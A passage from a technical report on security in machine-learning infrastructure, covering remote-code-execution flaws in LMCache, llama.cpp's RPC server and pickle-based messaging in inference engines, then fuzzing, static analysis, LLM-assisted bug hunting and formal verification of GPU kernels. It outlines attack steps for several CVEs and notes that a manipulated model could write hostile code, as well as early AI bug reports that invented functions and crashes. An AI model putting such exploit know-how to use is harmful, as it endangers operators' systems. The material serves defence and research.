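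The server accepts workers without authentication, on the assumption that only trusted ones can reach it. By default that is nearly true, since it accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. But a cache shared by several machines has to accept connections from outside. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, made the server listen on every network interface, so an operator who copied the example got an exposed server.

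The messages use MessagePack, a compact format for plain data that is much safer than pickle. However, MessagePack lets developers define extra data types, and LMCache defined one that contained a pickle. The server unpacked this pickle while reading the message's arguments, before it checked what type of message it had received. A stranger could therefore run code on the server with a single message. The code ran with the permissions of the LMCache process, which had superuser rights in the project's official containers.

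JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on October 7, 2026, when no fixed version existed. It advised operators to restrict the port to the local machine or a trusted network. It also warned that a firewall only reduces the risk, because any machine that can still connect can run code.

LMCache 0.5.6 has since fixed the flaw. By October 16, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed that version as fixed and included a partly machine-generated analysis of the changes. The developers removed pickle from the messages and now accept only listed data types. They also set the example configurations to accept connections only from the local machine and stopped running the containers as root. If one of these protections failed, the others would still help. A stranger who reached the port couldn't send code in a pickle, and someone who found another way to run code would start with fewer permissions.

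None of the listed changes adds authentication, although the vulnerability's entry classifies the flaw as a missing authentication check. Anyone who can reach the port may still be able to send the server valid requests, which could matter when several customers share a cache. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six more reports, alleging in some of them that strangers can read customers' cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed any of these reports when The Hacker News wrote about them.

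### llama.cpp: a copy to an empty tensor

llama.cpp has an optional program, the RPC server, that lets one machine use the memory and processors of others. A client connects to it, reserves memory there, sends tensors and asks for calculations. According to Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, the server has no built-in authentication. The developers assume that operators will follow the documentation, which calls this part of llama.cpp "fragile and insecure" and says never to run it on an open network.

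CVE-2026-137567, published in November 2026, is a memory-safety bug in this server. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) reproduces the official description, from which the attack can be reconstructed in outline:

1. The attacker connects and asks for the starting address of a block of memory. The server supplies it.
2. The attacker asks the server to copy one tensor onto another. The destination tensor has zero elements, and its address lies below the start of the block.
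3. The server skips its bounds check because the destination is empty.
4. The copy overwrites memory outside the block, which crashes the server or lets the attacker run code.

The code runs with whatever permissions the operator gave the server's process. The flaw affects builds from b11450 onward, and build b12658 fixes it. As of late November, Faisal had found no reports of attacks.

Similar flaws had appeared in the same server earlier in the year. In NVD's *CVE-2026-34159*, the server skipped all bounds checks on a tensor if the field identifying its memory block was zero, which let strangers read and write any of the process's memory. In both cases, a value that normally means "nothing here" turned off a check the server still needed. According to the description of CVE-2026-78147 in Debian's tracker, the earlier repair was inadequate because it rejected only the missing block and did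 not check the requested operation or its parameters. Faisal cites an analysis in which the November flaw is the third critical one in this server in about five weeks.

LMCache's remedy wouldn't have prevented these attacks, because they don't rely on pickle. The server's messages hold only numbers, and the C++ code used them without checking them. The documentation's warning is accurate, but it protects only operators who read it and whose networks are as private as they think.

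### Copied code, copied flaw

Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running programs, found ZeroMQ combined with pickle in several inference engines. According to Oligo's *ShadowMQ*, the search began in 2024 with Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models. Llama Stack received messages with `recv_pyobj`, a convenience function in ZeroMQ's Python library. The function unpickles whatever arrives, so it can run code, although its name doesn't suggest this.

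Oligo then found nearly identical code in engines from several other organizations. Some developers had copied entire files. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular inference engine, begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server contains code from both vLLM and SGLang.

| Software | Date | What its developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
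| vLLM | May 2025 | Left the flaw in an old engine that was off by default |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | May 2025 | Added a check that the sender knows a secret key |
| Max Server (Modular) | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack |

In vLLM's older engine, secondary machines connect to a primary machine and unpickle what it sends, so an attacker who took over the primary could run code on all the others. Oligo lists this flaw as fixed because a newer engine without it had become the default. The developers say in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* that they decided not to repair the old engine because the change would be "fairly invasive", and they advised anyone still using it to secure the network.

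According to Oligo, SGLang's developers made only incomplete fixes, and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the total doesn't show how many inference engines are vulnerable, but Oligo says some of the sockets clearly belonged to engines in production.

Publicity didn't end the problem. Researchers reported the same weakness in at least four engines in 2026:

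- LightLLM passed data from the network straight to pickle in its disaggregated mode, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-26220*.
- SGLang had two flaws of this kind in its disaggregated and multimodal features, and another in the handling of crash records, which Orca Security's *SGLang LLM framework RCE vulnerabilities* describes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) adds one in a backup feature.
- KTransformers read pickles from a socket that listened on every interface, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026).
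- LMDeploy used `recv_pyobj` and checked the type of the message only after unpickling it, as VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains.

These developers may have copied the code or made the same mistake independently. Several of the flaws are in disaggregated serving, a fairly new feature. It requires new channels between machines, and developers could make the mistake of using pickle for any of them.

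LMDeploy's case also shows a limit of firewalls. *CVE-2026-76850* explains that anyone who could reach a certain LMDeploy web address could tell the engine which machine to connect to. The engine then connected to that machine and unpickled its messages. A firewall that blocked incoming connections to the message socket wouldn't have prevented this, since the engine itself made the connection. LMDeploy's developers replaced pickle with JSON in version 0.16.0.

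### Is a private network enough?

Maintainers have good reasons to rely on network isolation. One firewall can protect every channel, including those that a dependency opens without the framework's developers knowing. It needs no changes to the code and doesn't slow traffic between GPUs. Authentication also creates work for operators, who have to give each machine a key, keep the keys secret and replace them when staff leave or a machine is compromised.

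The weakness of this approach is that it relies heavily on one barrier. The table shows how four measures would probably have affected attacks on the three systems described above.

| Measure | Ray | LMCache | llama.cpp's RPC server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall around the network | No effect, because the browser is already inside | Stops outsiders | Stops outsiders |
| Authentication | Stops the web page, which doesn't know the key | Stops anyone without the key | Stops anyone without the key |
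| Message format that can't carry code | No effect, because running submitted code is Ray's purpose | Stops the attack | No effect, because the messages held only numbers |
| Fewer permissions for the process | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

vLLM's own guide describes two more ways into a private network. Users of a vLLM server can send it links to pictures, which it downloads. Unless the operator restricts the permitted sites, a user can enter the address of an internal service, and the server will contact it from inside the network. The guide also covers an optional tool that runs Python code written by the model. The tool runs this code in a container, but the container isn't cut off from the network by default. If someone manipulates the model into writing hostile code, that code might attack PyTorch's unprotected channels directly.

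Blocking ports can also be too coarse. The guide tells operators to block every incoming connection except those to the port for users' requests. But on a server that generates text, that port also accepts requests to pause the service and change the model's parameters, and the API key doesn't block these either. A firewall therefore can't replace the proxy that vLLM's developers recommend. vLLM's gRPC interface, another way for programs to send it requests and commands, has no authentication or encryption, but it is off by default.

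The argument about speed is stronger for the arrays that GPUs exchange than for control messages. GPUs that share the layers of a model exchange large arrays many times for every token, so encrypting all of them could be slow. Control messages are small. If a server produces a token every 20 milliseconds and checking one control message per token takes 20 microseconds, the check would slow the server by 0.1%. The actual slowdown depends on the hardware and the number of messages, and PyTorch's developers could settle the question by publishing measurements for each kind of traffic.

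Replacing pickle looks like the best first step for control messages. Meta, Modular, LMCache and LMDeploy have all done it, and it protects the receiver even from a trusted machine that an attacker has taken over. Nvidia's secret key doesn't protect against that, because the attacker can use the hijacked machine's key to sign malicious messages. But a safer format would still let through harmful commands that contain no code, such as an instruction to stop the server, and the key blocks strangers from sending those, so the two measures work well together.

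A hijacked worker can still do harm by sending any command its role allows. Under least privilege, a worker that only needs to fetch cached results could not delete them or reconfigure the server. OpenSSH's monitor enforces this kind of limit by accepting only the requests that suit the current stage of a login. A cache server could similarly restrict each type of worker, but it would need authentication to know which worker sent a request.

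## How well do testing and code analysis find security flaws?

Automated testing finds many crashes and memory errors in framework operators, but it mostly misses flaws that cause neither. Traditional code analysis does worse. In a 2023 study, five such tools together found only about 1% of 410 known vulnerabilities. Newer tools that use language models have found bugs that both methods missed. Different tools find largely different bugs, so a clean result from one tool is weak evidence that a framework is secure.

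### Fuzzing one operator

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to provoke crashes or wrong results. To fuzz an operator, testers write a test harness, a small program that turns random bytes into arguments and calls the operator with them. Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, explain how their tool FlashFuzz does this for PyTorch's `fmod`, which divides the numbers in a tensor and returns the remainders:

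1. The harness reads the first byte, 19, and divides it by 12, the number of data types it supports. The remainder is 7, which stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers.
2. The second byte is 10. Divided by 4, it leaves a remainder of 2, so the tensor gets two dimensions.
3. The next eight bytes set the sizes of those dimensions to 3 and 4.
4. The harness fills the tensor's 12 entries from the bytes that follow and calls `fmod`.
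5. The fuzzer changes a byte and tries again. If the second byte becomes 11, for example, the remainder is 3 and the tensor gains a third dimension.

The fuzzer also records which branches of the code each input reaches. It keeps the inputs that reach new branches and changes them further, a method called coverage-guided fuzzing. FlashFuzz eventually generated a large negative number that crashed `fmod`, and PyTorch's developers confirmed the bug.

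Crashes are easy to detect, but a program can read or write the wrong memory and keep running. Testers can catch this by building the framework with AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks memory accesses and stops the program at the first illegal one. They can also run the same input on a CPU and a GPU and compare the results. FlashFuzz flags results that differ by more than roughly 1%, and cases where only one of the two fails. TensorFlow's `BiasAdd`, for example, added six numbers to each row of a two-by-six tensor on the CPU but aborted the whole process on the GPU with the same settings.

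### Why random arguments mostly fail

Operators reject most random arguments before doing any arithmetic. TensorFlow's `Conv2D`, which image classifiers use to find patterns in pictures, takes an input tensor and a filter tensor, each with four dimensions. It accepts six data types. The list of step sizes must begin and end with 1, and the filter must match the input's number of channels, such as the red, green and blue of a photo.

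Suppose a fuzzer picks each tensor's number of dimensions from 0 to 4, the data type from a list of 20, and every size and step from 1 to 16. The chance of meeting all these conditions is 1/5 × 1/5 × 6/20 × 1/16 × 1/16 × 1/16, or about one in 340,000. Nearly every attempt would fail a check before reaching the code where a memory error might be.

PyTorch and TensorFlow are harder to fuzz because their Python functions don't declare argument types. *Free Lunch for Testing* (2022) describes FreeFuzz, a tool that runs existing programs and models, records the arguments they pass, and starts fuzzing from those. It recorded valid arguments for 1,158 of 2,530 functions and found 49 bugs. Developers confirmed 38 of the bugs as new and fixed 21.

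FlashFuzz uses a language model to write a harness for each operator from its documentation. The harness for `Conv2D` always creates four dimensions, chooses among the six permitted types, sets the first and last steps to 1 and copies the channel count from the input to the filter. In tests lasting ten minutes per operator, 63% to 66% of FlashFuzz's inputs for PyTorch and 92% to 95% of those for TensorFlow passed the checks. The TensorFlow figure is probably too high, because TensorFlow performs some of its checks only in Python and FlashFuzz calls the C++ code directly.

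A high pass rate isn't enough, however. Qin and colleagues removed the ready-made functions that FlashFuzz's harnesses use to build tensors of varied types and shapes. More of the PyTorch inputs then passed the checks (77%, up from 65%), but the inputs reached fewer than half as many branches and no longer caused any crashes. A fuzzer also needs inputs that are only just valid or slightly invalid, since a missing or faulty check lets these through.

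### IvySyn: from the C++ code back to Python

Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *IvySyn*, avoided the problem of undeclared types by testing the C++ code first. C++ functions state the type of every argument, so a fuzzer can choose suitable values without help from a person. IvySyn works as follows:

1. It finds the C++ code of each operator and adds testing code around it.
2. It runs the framework's own Python tests. When one of them reaches an operator, the testing code takes over and calls that operator repeatedly. The operator therefore runs with everything around it properly set up.
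3. It replaces the arguments with others of the right type that are likely to cause trouble, such as empty tensors, dimensions of size zero and extreme numbers. The team chose these after studying about 240 TensorFlow CVEs and some PyTorch bug reports.
4. If the operator crashes, IvySyn saves the arguments.
5. It looks up which Python function calls the operator and writes a short Python program that passes in the same arguments.

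The Python program shows that the crash is reachable through the framework's public interface. Some crashes aren't. IvySyn fuzzed 1,159 operators and crashed 184 of them, but it could reproduce only 135 of the crashes from Python. Of the 32 PyTorch crashes it couldn't reproduce, 31 were in C++ code that no Python function exposes.

As a result, developers fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities and assigned 39 CVEs. Christou and colleagues examined the 135 reproducible crashes with AddressSanitizer. Most were of limited use to an attacker, because 104 could only stop the program. Another 27 involved memory reads or writes that an attacker might be able to control, and the remaining four were in GPU code, which the tool couldn't analyze.

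The CVE count also depends on TensorFlow's policy at the time. Twenty-two of the 39 CVEs were for aborts, in which TensorFlow shuts itself down after an internal check fails. The same crashes would probably lead to far fewer CVEs under the current, narrower policy.

Christou and colleagues found that knowing the argument types helped more than tracking coverage. On 308 TensorFlow operators, IvySyn, which doesn't track coverage, found 80 crashes, while Google's coverage-guided fuzzer Atheris found 47. With IvySyn's type information, Atheris found 64 but took about nine times as long as IvySyn. FlashFuzz has since done well by combining coverage tracking with carefully built arguments, but Qin and colleagues didn't test it against IvySyn, so it's unclear how much coverage tracking contributes.

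### Fuzzing after every change

A single round of fuzzing can't catch bugs that developers add later, so a pipeline based on the Sydr-Fuzz toolset runs within continuous integration, the automatic builds and tests that accompany changes to a project's code. Its developers first analyzed which parts an attacker might reach in PyTorch, TensorFlow and related projects such as h5py, a library for reading HDF5 files. They then wrote harnesses to fuzz those parts.

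The pipeline fuzzes these targets and reduces the collected inputs to a smaller set that still reaches the same code. It then sorts the crashes, estimates their severity so that developers can start with the worst, and measures how much code the tests covered. It found three new bugs, and its developers proposed a fix for each. This total isn't comparable with IvySyn's much larger one, because IvySyn tested every operator it could, including those an outsider was unlikely to reach.

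File loaders are in some ways easier to fuzz than operators. A model file is already a string of bytes, so a fuzzer can change a few bytes of a valid file without a complicated harness. llama.cpp's GGUF parser seems well suited to this because it has had repeated errors in calculating sizes.

### Five static analysis tools and 410 known flaws

Static analysis examines code without running it, so in principle it can find a bug that no test triggers. In a 2023 study, *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues collected 410 vulnerability fixes: 245 in TensorFlow, 60 in MXNet, 58 in PyTorch and 47 in Mlpack, a C++ library for machine learning. They ran five static analysis tools on the affected files as they were before each fix, then checked by hand whether any warning described the actual flaw.

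The tools detected only about 1% to 1.5% of the flaws. This is a range because the paper's counts differ. The total is five in the abstract and four in a later summary, and the list of detected flaws includes six different files. The 0.01% in the abstract is an arithmetic error. Flawfinder and RATS made all the correct detections. Cppcheck, Infer and the Clang Static Analyzer made none, although Clang produced the most warnings. In an earlier study that Shiri Harzevili and colleagues cite, such tools detected 20% to 53% of the vulnerabilities in a set of ordinary programs.

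Flawfinder and RATS search source code for C and C++ functions known to be risky, such as those that copy text without checking its length. The flaws in machine learning libraries rarely involve these functions. More often, an operator reads the size of a tensor's second dimension without checking that the tensor has one. To detect this, a tool has to identify that a user can supply the tensor, trace it through the code and confirm that nothing checks its shape before the read.

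The other three tools analyze the code's structure but don't account for the framework's own conventions. In one TensorFlow flaw, a malformed PNG image caused an operator to stop before it released the memory reserved for decoding. A stranger could exploit a flaw like this in the photo-labeling service by uploading damaged pictures until the memory ran out. Cppcheck missed the TensorFlow flaw because it didn't recognize the function that releases the memory, and its analysis was too simple to detect that the early exit skipped that function.

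### Language models that read the code

Language models can supply some of this missing knowledge. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Rise From The Ashes*, built Phoenix, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to look for places where PyTorch's Python, C++ and GPU code make different assumptions about a tensor:

1. The model summarizes 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 common types of software weakness as patterns to look for.
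2. For each pattern, it names a function where the bug might occur, and an ordinary search retrieves that function's code.
3. It writes a structured description of how the tensor's properties, such as its shape and data type, pass from one layer to the next.
4. It checks whether each layer respects what the others expect, and reports any mismatch.

One of the bugs was a missing pair of parentheses in the code that GPUs use to signal each other. The program should have divided the size of a memory area by the space each channel needs, which is the entry size times the number of processes. With 2,048 bytes, four-byte entries and eight processes, that gives 2,048 / (4 × 8), or 64 channels. Without the parentheses, the program divided by 4 and then multiplied by 8, which gives 4,096. A check based on that limit would accept channels far outside the memory area. Phoenix needed only the source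 code to find the bug, while a fuzzer would have to run on a machine with the right distributed GPU setup.

Phoenix raised 36 alarms, and Yang and colleagues judged 31 of them to be real bugs. PyTorch's developers have confirmed 26 and merged 20 of the team's patches. On the same code, the Python security checker Bandit raised 172 alarms, of which one was a real bug, and the Clang Static Analyzer raised 218, all false. When the team removed Phoenix's step of retrieving real code, false alarms rose from 14% to 60% of all alarms, partly because the model described code that didn't exist.

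These results don't show what share of PyTorch's flaws Phoenix can find, because Yang and colleagues counted the mistakes among its alarms. They did not start from known flaws and count the misses, as the 2023 study did. Many of the 31 bugs, such as misleading error information and inefficient code, also have little to do with security.

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes InfraScope, a system that takes a published flaw in one project and uses AI agents (language models that can search files and run tools) to look for the same mistake in others. For example, LLaMA-Factory, a program for adapting language models, let a user of its web page name a file that it then loaded as an unrestricted pickle. InfraScope found the same problem in ms-swift, a similar program. There, the file name reached PyTorch's loading function through an operating-system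 command, so a tool that only traced function calls could have missed the connection.

Dong and colleagues gave InfraScope descriptions of eight published flaws and had it search 20 projects for similar ones. It reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, found slightly more real flaws from the same descriptions but used over seven times as many tokens. This test and a separate case study uncovered more than 20 new vulnerabilities. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them by publication, and four had CVEs. This kind of search suits inference engines well because their developers have often copied each other's code or repeated the same pickle mistake.

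### From a crash to an accepted security flaw

Some reported totals for these tools count crashes and others count confirmed bugs, so the table separates these stages. It includes Orion, a fuzzer from *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) that chooses its inputs using 33 causes of past TensorFlow and PyTorch vulnerabilities. A dash means the study gives no separate figure.

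| Tool | Found or reported | Confirmed by developers | Received a CVE | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeFuzz (2022) | 49 bugs | 38 | – | 21 |
| IvySyn (2022) | 184 crashes, 135 reproduced from Python | 61 | 39 | 61 |
| Orion (2023) | 135 reports | 76, of which 69 were new | – | 7 |
| FlashFuzz (2025) | 47 reports | 41 | – | 8 |
| Phoenix (2026) | 36 alarms, 31 judged real | 26 | – | 20 |
| InfraScope (2026) | More than 20 new flaws | 11 | 4 | – |

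The numbers shrink at each stage partly because developers reject some reports. PyTorch's developers rejected four of FlashFuzz's because the behavior matched the documentation or they considered the difference between CPU and GPU results acceptable. Some reports were also recent when the studies appeared, so developers may have fixed more of the bugs since.

A confirmed bug may not be a security flaw. FlashFuzz made PyTorch hang by making it list every way to choose ten items from 11, with repeats allowed. There are only 184,756 combinations, but PyTorch built all 26 billion ordered selections and then discarded nearly all of them. Other users have run into this bug too, but it threatens security only if a stranger can choose the number of items and the length of the list on a machine that other people rely on.

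Fourteen of the 42 confirmed or pending bugs that FlashFuzz found were cases where the CPU and GPU produced different results. These bugs matter a lot to someone who needs correct results, but most are probably useless to an attacker.

### What a clean run leaves open

When a fuzzer finds no flaws in a framework, the result is hard to interpret unless the testers also publish what they covered, how long they ran it and which checks they used. The result applies only to the operators tested, with one kind of input, on one version of the software. FlashFuzz supports 1,151 of the 1,576 PyTorch functions its developers considered suitable, and 662 of 1,452 in TensorFlow. IvySyn fuzzed 412 of TensorFlow's 669 C++ operators, partly because the framework's own tests didn't reach the rest.

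Even on the same operators, tools find different bugs. Qin and colleagues compared FlashFuzz with TitanFuzz, which uses a language model to write whole test programs. On the TensorFlow operators that both support, FlashFuzz found 25 crashes and TitanFuzz found 13, with only one crash in common. Yang and colleagues had a similar result in PyTorch. TitanFuzz and another fuzzer, WhiteFox, found 20 bugs between them, and Phoenix found only one of those. There are probably many bugs that none of these tools has found.

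AI models reading the same code also tend to find different flaws. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test in which the company Echo gave three leading models the same instructions and the same three open-source projects. After removing repeats and false alarms, Echo had 121 potential issues. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one. A second scan with a different model is therefore likely to find something new, although someone still has to check whether each finding matters.

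Researchers can measure what a fuzzer misses by running it on software with known bugs. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (2023) tested three fuzzers this way, using real bugs from PyTorch and TensorFlow's records. Counting the new bugs a fuzzer finds can't show what it misses, because the total number of bugs is unknown.

Some flaws don't cause a crash. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for silent bugs, which give wrong results without any error. Many of the worst security flaws are silent too. The `safe_mode` bypasses in Keras, for example, involved no memory error, so a fuzzer that looked only for crashes would have missed them.

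Timing bugs are also hard to find, because a harness that makes one call at a time can't trigger them. Tokarev and Itach found the two most severe llama.cpp flaws by tracing each object's lifetime in memory. They first worked out how a single thread loads and runs a model. They then lined up two threads on a timeline and looked for moments when one could release memory that the other was still using. Finally, they built tests to see which of those moments could occur.

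### What maintainers think of the reports

According to Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), open-source projects could expect a report from a language model to be "slop" in 2025. By July 2026, such reports usually described a real bug, though they were often wrong about how serious or exploitable it was.

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the same pattern at curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Early AI reports were polite and confident but described functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. Stenberg, who maintains curl, stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. The reports then returned in large numbers, and most were accurate about the code. However, many described ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, and others were duplicates because several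 people had run the same tools.

Better reports can mean more work for maintainers. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about an invented function, but Stenberg says a plausible report takes hours or days to assess. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, but the reports rarely include a fix. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, described their processes as "bursting at the seams" in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026).

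llama.cpp's volunteer maintainers seem to be under similar pressure, although none of these three accounts is about a machine learning framework. An earlier version of their security policy allowed people to find flaws and write reports with AI if they disclosed this and reviewed the report thoroughly. The version from early 2026 rejects reports written exclusively by AI and requires a working proof of concept. ngxson's change narrowing the definition of a vulnerability took effect on January 11, 2026.

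Requiring a proof of concept is a sensible way to filter out invented flaws, and it adds almost no work for people who use fuzzers, since a fuzzer already produces the crashing input. It is harder on people who find flaws by reading code, especially if the flaws are timing bugs like those in llama.cpp's server, which can take many attempts to demonstrate.

Including a patch with a bug report may help more than any rule about AI, because a correct patch saves the maintainer work. Stanley agreed with another member of the mailing list that people who publish flaws found with AI should at least use it to write a possible patch too. Phoenix's developers submitted patches, and PyTorch merged 20 for their 31 bugs, whereas developers had fixed only eight of the 47 bugs that FlashFuzz's team reported. The patches may not explain the whole gap, since the bugs were different and developers may have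 had less time to act on the FlashFuzz reports.

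## What can be proved about a framework's code?

Researchers have proved facts about parts of frameworks, but apparently not about a whole production framework. They have proved that some GPU programs stay within their memory, that some operators match their mathematical definitions, and that some compiler rules and training plans preserve a model's results. Only the proofs about memory directly concern security. None of this work limits which files or network addresses a framework may use.

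Formal verification means proving mathematically that code meets a specification, a precise statement of what the code should do. The proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas a fuzzer tries only some inputs.

### Four different claims

| What someone might prove | Example of a mistake this rules out | Bearing on security |
|---|---|---|
| Memory accesses stay in bounds | An operator reads past the end of a tensor | Direct, since such errors can leak data or let an attacker run code |
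| An operator matches its mathematical definition | An operator leaves half its results blank | Mostly correctness |
| A compiler preserves meaning | A shortcut works for lists of numbers but not for tables | Mostly correctness, unless the compiler removes a safety check |
| A distributed computation equals the single-machine one | The GPUs never add up their partial results | Correctness |

A wrong result can still threaten security if some protection depends on it, as with the random noise that hides personal data in training.

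### A bounds proof

A framework usually keeps a tensor's numbers in one long buffer, whatever the tensor's shape. For each dimension k, it records a size nₖ and a stride sₖ, which is how far to move in the buffer for one step along that dimension. It also records an offset, the position of the first element. The element with indices i₁, i₂, …, counted from zero, is at the offset plus i₁s₁ + i₂s₂ + … .

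Suppose the tensor has at least one element, and neither the offset nor any stride is negative. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Each index iₖ is at most nₖ − 1. The strides aren't negative, so iₖsₖ is at most (nₖ − 1)sₖ.
2. Adding these up, no position can exceed the offset plus the sum of (nₖ − 1)sₖ.
3. The last element, where every index is nₖ − 1, is at exactly that position.
4. The first element is at the offset, which is the smallest position and isn't negative.

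Every access is in bounds if and only if the largest position is less than the buffer's length. For a tensor with shape (3, 4), strides (4, 1) and offset 0, the largest position is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. A buffer of length 12 has positions 0 to 11, so the tensor fits. With an offset of 1, the last element would be at position 12, outside the buffer.

An empty tensor needs its own case because it has no first or last element. With shape (3, 0) and the same strides, the formula gives 2 × 4 + (−1) × 1 = 7. A program that relied on the formula would reject this tensor if its buffer were also empty, although there is nothing to read. With shape (0, 4), the formula gives −1, which wraps around to a huge number if the program uses unsigned integers. An empty tensor is safe as long as the program accesses none of its elements. llama.cpp's RPC server broke this rule when it skipped the check when a tensor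 was empty but still copied data to it.

The proof also assumes that integers never overflow, which a complete bounds proof would have to establish. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a GPU program that shrinks images. The program multiplies two 32-bit numbers to find a position and only then converts the result to 64 bits. If the numbers are 65,536 and 32,768, the product is 2,147,483,648, one more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold.

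### Memory safety in GPU programs

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a GPU and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Thousands of threads run the same GPU kernel at once, so a proof must also rule out data races, in which one thread writes to memory while another uses it, with no fixed order between the two accesses.

KernelArmor, built mainly at Nvidia, uses AI to write most of the proof:

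1. A language model, GPT-6 Astra in the tests, adds annotations to the code. They state what must hold when the GPU kernel starts, what stays true in each loop, and which threads may use which memory.
2. A separate check confirms that the model changed only the annotations.
3. VerCors, a verification tool, tries to prove that every access is safe.
4. If the proof fails, the language model revises its annotations, within a fixed number of attempts.

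Chatterjee and colleagues tested KernelArmor on 740 implementations containing 1,370 GPU kernels.

| Collection | Implementations | Proved safe | Potential bug | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and emerging AI workloads | 64 | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Carefully optimized code | 28 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Generated solutions to KernelBench, a set of PyTorch tasks | 648 | 48 | 540 | 60 |
| All | 740 | 84 (11.4%) | 582 (78.6%) | 74 (10.0%) |

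Despite the high rate of potential bugs, most of this code may work in ordinary use. Integer overflow was the main problem in 311 of the 582 cases, and it often requires enormous tensors. Another 175 involved misaligned accesses, where a GPU kernel reads several numbers at once from an address that doesn't support such a read. These bugs matter most if an untrusted user can choose the tensor's size or layout.

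Using the verifier while the code is being written worked much better. In another test, an AI agent wrote and improved GPU kernels for 11 tasks, with seven runs per task. When each new best version had to pass verification by KernelArmor, all 77 runs ended with a verified kernel, and the kernels were 99% as fast as those from unrestricted runs. Without this requirement, only 12 runs ended with a verifiable kernel. The median verification time was 1.45 hours per run.

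KernelArmor's guarantee depends on the stated starting conditions and on VerCors's model of the GPU. It also depends on external libraries, such as Nvidia's cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, behaving as described.

*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) checked GPU kernels from 12 widely used libraries and compilers. It analyzes PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia GPUs, to find data races, memory that a program releases or reuses too early, and results that differ from a reference. Of 189 configurations, it verified 105 and flagged 64 for possible errors. Most of the rest used features it doesn't support. Developers have confirmed and fixed bugs it found in several libraries, including vLLM.

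One of these bugs shows why passing tests is poor evidence that multithreaded code is correct. A GPU kernel in FlashMLA, a library for language models, reused a buffer that other threads might still be reading. The kernel passed all 1,534 test cases, but 637 of them gave wrong results when the researchers slightly delayed those reads.

SentryWard has so far checked only 11 configurations from among PyTorch's thousands of operators, and verified eight of them. Each result applies to one fixed set of tensor shapes, so it offers no protection if an attacker can choose another shape.

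### Does an operator compute the right thing?

Tests can miss even obvious mistakes in an operator's results. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, examined KernelBench's test for softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. A GPU kernel that skipped half the results passed because the test tolerated errors of 0.0001. Each row had 393,216 numbers, so a typical correct result was only about 0.0000025.

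Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents write GPU kernels in Kuiper, a programming language that requires a proof along with the code. The agents produced verified solutions for all 100 tasks in KernelBench's first level. Kuiper guarantees that these solutions are free of memory errors and data races. The proofs also show that the formulas are right, though some proofs don't bound rounding errors.

Proofs about code often ignore rounding because exact numbers are easier to reason about. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) included rounding by using 32-bit floating-point numbers. They had AI agents write GPU kernels for 30 tasks and verify them in Lean, a language whose checker verifies each step of a proof. For functions such as the exponential, whose rounding varies between systems, they assumed that PyTorch and the GPU kernel give identical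 results. This assumption holds if both use the same device and library routine, but it can fail if PyTorch runs on a CPU.

*LARK* (2026), another system that uses Lean, also treats integers as exact. Its proofs therefore don't cover overflow, the most common problem that KernelArmor found. An operator proved to match its definition could still access the wrong memory when it runs.

More capable verifiers need more trusted code. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) introduced Volta, which checks whether two GPU kernels compute the same function. *AI as a Compiler* (2026) extended Volta to newer GPU features, which increased the code that users have to trust from 42,000 to 60,000 lines. A mistake in how Volta models any new instruction could make it accept a wrong program. In *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026), Koska, Koska and Koska describe GPU programs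 directly in Lean, which lets them handle more complicated control flow. So far they have proved the correctness of simple versions of matrix multiplication, a fast attention method and a three-part language-model component.

### Compilers that rewrite tensor programs

A tensor compiler speeds up a model by replacing groups of operators with faster equivalents. The XLA compiler has hundreds of rules for these replacements in its algebraic simplifier. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tried to prove 175 of them correct for tensors of any size and any number of dimensions.

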